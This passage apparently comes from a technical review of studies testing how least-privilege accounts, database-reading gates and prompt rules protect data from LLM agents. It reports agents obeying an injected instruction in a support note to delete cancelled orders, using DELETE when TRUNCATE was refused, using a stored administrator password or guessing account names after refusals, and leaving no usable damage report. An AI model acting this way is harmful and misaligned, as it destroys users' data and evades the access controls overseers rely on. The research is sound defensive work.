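Four of the 12 main tasks were routine, such as marking an order as shipped. The other eight contained a hazard that wasn't mentioned in the prompt. In one, the disk was 95% full and the user wanted space freed. In another, the user asked for a summary of recent support notes, one of which contained an instruction for automated assistants to delete every cancelled order. Each system had 432 trials per account, covering the 12 tasks in three wordings with four models and three repeats. The researchers left out the denylists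 and the backups, so this part measures least privilege alone.

The table shows the share of trials that permanently lost protected rows. The last two columns exclude losses from a spare copy of the orders table, which the researchers had put in the production database.

| System | Any protected rows, default account | Any protected rows, least privilege | Original rows, default account | Original rows, least privilege |
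|---|---|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL | 13.7% | 5.1% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| MySQL | 15.3% | 6.9% | 7.2% | 6.7% |
| SQLite | 15.5% | No accounts | 6.3% | No accounts |
| ClickHouse | 3.9% | 3.7% | 3.9% | 3.5% |
| Cassandra | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| MongoDB | 6.9% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| Valkey | 13.2% | 0.2% | 11.1% | 0.0% |
| Kafka | 11.3% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 0.0% |
| OpenSearch | 10.9% | 3.7% | 3.2% | 3.0% |

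On PostgreSQL and MySQL, least privilege more than halved the losses but saved almost no original rows, because it mostly protected the spare copy. Like `orders_backup` in the shop, this copy was in the same database as the data it duplicated. Across the nine systems, 392 trials with the default account ended in permanent loss. In 215 of them, only the copy lost rows. In 154 of those 215, the user had told the agent to remove every table not on a list, and the copy wasn't on the list. Least privilege prevented these losses because the restricted account couldn't drop tables.

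The original rows were mostly lost to statements that both accounts could run:

| Trials that lost original rows | PostgreSQL, default account | PostgreSQL, least privilege | MySQL, default account | MySQL, least privilege |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarize notes, one with a planted instruction | 11 | 11 | 10 | 10 |
| Free some disk space | 9 | 10 | 15 | 13 |
| Fix a failing revenue report | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
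| Remove tables that are not on a list | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 21 | 21 | 31 | 29 |

Agents that obeyed the planted instruction used `DELETE`, which the restricted account permits. In the disk-space task, the restricted account couldn't run `TRUNCATE` or `DROP TABLE`, but some agents deleted rows from the same table instead. This happened in 6 of 36 trials on PostgreSQL and 8 of 36 on MySQL. The agents still had a full disk to deal with, and `DELETE` was the nearest statement that worked, so this can happen without hostile intent. A rule against `TRUNCATE` therefore also needs a limit on deleted rows.

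Least privilege worked much better where it blocked the operation that caused most losses. On Valkey, most losses came from commands that empty a whole database, and the restricted account couldn't run them. Part of the improvement reflects the test's layout, though, because production data was in the database where every Valkey connection starts. Agents that forgot to switch to staging emptied production in 23 of the 57 trials with losses. On Kafka, the researchers withheld permission to delete topics (named streams of messages) or individual records, and no protected records stayed lost.

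Least privilege made little difference on ClickHouse for another reason. It mainly prevented damage that an administrator could have reversed within eight minutes. Before any recovery, it cut the number of trials with losses from 68 to 16, but ClickHouse's own undo cut that number to 17 without least privilege.

The restriction did little harm to routine work. On PostgreSQL, the agents completed 93.8% of the routine tasks with the default account and 94.4% with the restricted one. The largest drop was 9 percentage points, on Cassandra. On Valkey, Kafka and MongoDB, the agents failed most routine tasks with either account, so the test couldn't have detected any harm from the restriction. The restricted account also blocks schema changes that a user has asked for.

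#### What agents did after a refusal

The researchers stored an administrator's password in an application table to see whether a restricted agent would use it. Agents came across the password in 106 of 4,032 trials and used it in 24 of those. In 18 of the 24, they were trying to make a schema change that the user had requested and the database had refused. In a separate task that also required more authority than the agents had, they guessed other account names in 127 of 288 trials. The databases rejected every guess.

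The PocketOS agent did the same when it found a token in an unrelated file. A restricted account or a gate protects the data only if the agent can't reach a more powerful account.

People also can't rely on an agent's own report to learn what needs restoring. Kaya and colleagues found that at least a fifth of the damaging trials ended without a report usable for repairing the data, usually because the agent ran out of turns before writing one.

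#### How far to trust the percentages

The 432 trials for each system aren't independent, because they come from only 12 tasks and repeats of a task usually ended the same way. When the researchers accounted for the small number of tasks and wordings, the interval around MySQL's 15.3% was 7.2% to 25.0%. When they treated each task as a single observation, no system's improvement was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The explanation of which permission blocks which statement is therefore better supported than the exact rates.

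The team registered its design and main hypotheses before the trials, which limits its freedom to choose a flattering result, but it added the measure of original rows after seeing the first results. The team also develops LibreDB Studio, a database tool whose read-only behavior relies on the database's own controls, so it has an interest in a result that favors permissions over pattern matching. It disclosed this and published the trial records.

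### Gates that read the database

A gate can also affect whether the agent finishes its job. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested this on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, the customer service benchmark also used to test FORGE and NOMOS. The airline's tools accept any well-formed call. For example, the tool that cancels a reservation checks that the reservation exists, but not that the airline's policy allows the cancellation. An agent can therefore break the policy without getting an error. In 78% of the failures, the database ended up wrong although no tool had reported a problem.

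Reddy and colleagues put four gates in front of the tools. Each gate is a small program that reads the relevant records, applies one rule from the airline's policy, and allows the call or refuses it with a reason. No gate uses a language model. If a gate crashes, the call goes ahead.

With OpenAI's small model gpt-4o-mini, the share of successful runs rose from 29.6% to 42.0% across 50 tasks with five runs each. A repeat with 15 new runs per task gave almost the same improvement, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The share of tasks that the agent completed in all five original runs rose from 8% to 26%.

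The replication used new random seeds, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But it reused the same 50 tasks, and the researchers had written the gates for that airline's policy, so it doesn't establish that the gates would work as well on new tasks. The choice of tasks matters a great deal, since the same gates raised success by 30 points on eight tasks picked because they were rich in policy violations.

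The improvement occurred mainly where a gate intervened:

| Tasks, with gpt-4o-mini | Success without gates | Success with gates | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 tasks in which a gate refused a call | 13.8% | 33.1% | +19.2 points |
| 24 tasks in which no gate did | 46.7% | 51.7% | +5.0 points, within chance |

Weighting each change by its share of the tasks gives the overall gain:

(26/50 × 19.2) + (24/50 × 5.0) ≈ 12.4 points

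In one task, the user gives false information to obtain a cancellation that the policy forbids. The agent passed at most 1 of 16 runs without gates and all 16 with them. The gate checked the booking record, so the user's false information didn't affect it. But a refusal doesn't always lead the agent to a solution: in another task, the gate repeatedly blocked the agent, which failed all five runs.

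#### One reliable gate and one bad one

Reddy and colleagues then checked whether each refusal was correct, meaning that the benchmark's reference solution also avoids the refused call. They audited five gates, the four above and one more.

| Gate | Refusals | Correct refusals | Success after removing the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the reservation eligible for cancellation? | 161 | 161 (100%) | 2 points lower |
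| Has the agent read the record it wants to change? | 90 | 70 (78%) | 3 points higher |
| Does the baggage change follow the allowance? | 42 | 2 (5%) | 3 points higher |
| Does the change follow the basic economy rules? | 18 | 15 (83%) | 6 points higher |
| Does the call leave the number of passengers unchanged? | 9 | 9 (100%) | 4 points higher |

The baggage gate refused 40 changes that the agent should have made. It always gives the same answer when given the same facts, so it will repeat those mistakes. To audit a gate, someone has to decide which refusals were right, which is easy in a benchmark with reference solutions and slower on a company's own traffic. Each gate is still worth auditing separately, because the overall success rate did not show that the baggage gate was bad.

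The researchers credit the cancellation gate with almost all of the gain. That gate made half of the refusals, and all of its refusals were correct, which supports their claim. Their removal test is weaker evidence, because a 2-point drop could easily be chance. The success rate even rose when they removed the passenger gate, which had made no wrong refusals.

The tests didn't include the obvious alternative of stating the same rules more forcefully in the prompt. Some of the improvement may also come from the reason given with each refusal rather than the refusal itself.

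#### A stronger model, and tools with their own rules

With GPT-5.2, a much more capable model than gpt-4o-mini, the same gates raised the success rate from 61.2% to 71.6%. The interval around the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 percentage points, and nobody has replicated the result. GPT-5.2 still attempted calls that the policy forbids, but less often. The gates refused at least one call in 43 of its 250 runs, compared with 83 of 250 for gpt-4o-mini. In three tasks, the gates refused calls and the success rate fell.

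Reddy and colleagues also tried gates on eight of the benchmark's retail tasks, where the tools enforce many of the rules themselves. For example, if an order is no longer pending, the tool for cancelling it returns an error and changes nothing. A correct gate adds little here, and a faulty one can block calls that the tool would rightly have accepted. With gates, the number of successful runs fell from 40 to 37 of 64, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers also found a bug in one gate that blocked corrected calls.

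FORGE's results fit this explanation, since FORGE helped the airline agent much more than the retail one. But NOMOS reduced policy violations in retail, so the retail tools evidently don't enforce every rule. Eight tasks are too few to establish that there are no violations for gates to prevent in retail.

For the shop, a general `run_sql` tool resembles the airline's tools, because the database accepts statement C from any account with permission to delete, whatever the company's policy on old orders. A gate has less to check if a typed tool checks an order's status before cancelling it. If the database already blocks the deletion of orders with unpaid invoices, the gate doesn't need to repeat that rule.

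### Rules that the agent reads

In *Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?*, Ye (2026) mainly studied how documentation helps agents write correct SQL. The agents answered questions about a payments database, and no task required changing it. Ye compared four arrangements, using four models and 401 questions, for a total of 6,416 runs.

In two arrangements, the agent had a plain SQL tool and no rules about writing to the database. In the two governed arrangements, the prompt listed the tables the agent could read and the operations it must not use, such as `DELETE`, `DROP` and `CREATE`. A checker behind the governed tools parsed each statement with SQLGlot and refused anything forbidden.

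| Model | Attempted changes without rules | Attempted changes in the governed arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 119 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 25 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 166 | 0 |

The governed agents never submitted a statement that would have changed the database, so the checker had none to stop. Ye concludes that the written rules deterred the agents from trying. The result is less relevant to deletions than it appears from the totals.

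Most of the 166 statements weren't attempts to destroy anything. GLM made 119 of them, all of which involved creating temporary tables to hold intermediate results. SQL offers other ways to do that within a single read, and GPT-5.6 used them even when no rules were in place. The rules therefore blocked a convenience that the agents could do without. In two cases without rules, agents wrote permanent tables to the database. One was DeepSeek, which switched to them after its temporary table disappeared between calls, and the other was Claude Sonnet 5.

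Besides the rules, the governed agents had nine tools instead of about three, instructions to look things up, and tool descriptions that mentioned that queries were checked. Ye removed the documentation in one governed setup and still saw no attempts, so the documentation wasn't the cause. But no setup had the governed tools without the rules, so the agents may have held back partly because they could read that queries were checked.

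The runs also don't test the checker, because it received no forbidden change. Ye confirmed separately, on a copy of the database, that it refuses the main kinds of write, but that test doesn't measure how the checker would handle a statement that SQLGlot misreads.

#### Why instructions can work in a test and fail at a company

In the Replit and PocketOS cases, agents destroyed data despite written instructions. Ye saw no forbidden attempts in about 3,000 usable governed runs, but this doesn't contradict those cases. If one run in 1,000 led to a forbidden attempt, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 3,000 runs (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At that rate, a company with 1,000 runs a day would average one attempt a day.

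Kaya and colleagues also found that agents obeyed a code freeze. The user told the agent not to change anything and asked how many orders had been cancelled, and no agent changed any data in 612 trials. As in Ye's study, the agent could finish the task without breaking the rule. The PocketOS agent, however, was trying to fix a problem and wrongly thought the deletion would solve it.

Instructions are also vulnerable to other text that the agent reads. On PostgreSQL, agents obeyed the instruction planted in the support note in 22 of the 51 trials in which they read the note. Their prompt didn't forbid deletions, so the test doesn't show whether a clear prohibition would have prevented this.

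It makes sense to put the gate's rules in the prompt too, because the agent then wastes fewer calls on statements the gate will refuse, and reviewers see fewer requests. But a low number of attempts is no reason to remove the gate, because the attempts that remain are the ones in which the agent misunderstood the rule, forgot it or thought it didn't apply.

### Results for the strongest models

The three studies counted different outcomes, so their percentages can't rank the protections against each other.

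| Study | What it counted | Protections tested | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaya and colleagues, scripted part | Permanent loss of protected rows | Least privilege, text-pattern denylists and backups | None |
| Kaya and colleagues, live agents | Permanent loss of protected rows | Least privilege | Small open-weight models |
| Reddy and colleagues | Tasks with the correct final result | Gates that read the database | gpt-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 |
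| Ye | Attempts to change the database | Rules in the prompt and a parser-based checker | Two small, fast models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 |

None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, but the results that depend only on software should still apply to them. PostgreSQL rejects a `DROP` from an account without the necessary permission, whichever model wrote the statement. Backups, transactions and snapshots work the same way for every model, provided the database has the same version and settings. Least privilege will also still allow a stronger model to delete every row of a table it has permission to delete from.

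The loss rates from the live trials should not carry over to other models, since they depend on how often a model makes mistakes. They may not fall quickly as models become more capable. In a smaller comparison with the default account, models with 4 billion, 9 billion and 35 billion parameters permanently lost data in 12.0%, 10.8% and 12.7% of trials, even though the largest was much better at routine tasks on some systems. On OpenSearch, the two models that handled routine tasks well lost protected data in 27% of the hazardous trials, compared with 6% for the two that handled them badly. An agent has to be able to use a database before it can carry out a harmful request there. But all of these models are small, so a trend among them is weak evidence about the largest models, which may be better at noticing that a table is a backup or that a note contains a planted instruction.

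The gains in task success will probably shrink as models break the rules less often. With GPT-5.2, gates refused calls in 18 of the 50 airline tasks and raised success on those by 33.3 points. If a newer model broke the policy in only two of the 50 tasks, the same improvement on those two would add just 1.3 points overall (2/50 × 33.3). The gate could still be worth having, because a single deletion can do more harm than many failed bookings.

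A gate's precision may rise or fall when the agent's model changes. The baggage gate would make the same mistake on the same call, but a stronger model proposes different calls. A gate that rarely refused anything correct from a weak agent could start to block valid solutions that a stronger agent finds and the rule's author didn't think of. Teams should therefore repeat the audit when they change models as well as when they change rules.

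In Ye's test, GPT-5.6 attempted no unnecessary writes even without rules, which gives some reason to expect fewer of them from stronger models. It gives less reason to expect fewer harmful deletions in tasks that call for deleting something. When Kaya and colleagues' agents removed the spare copy of the orders table, most were doing exactly what the user had asked. A better model might have asked first, but keeping the copy where the agent's account couldn't reach it would have saved it whether or not the model asked.
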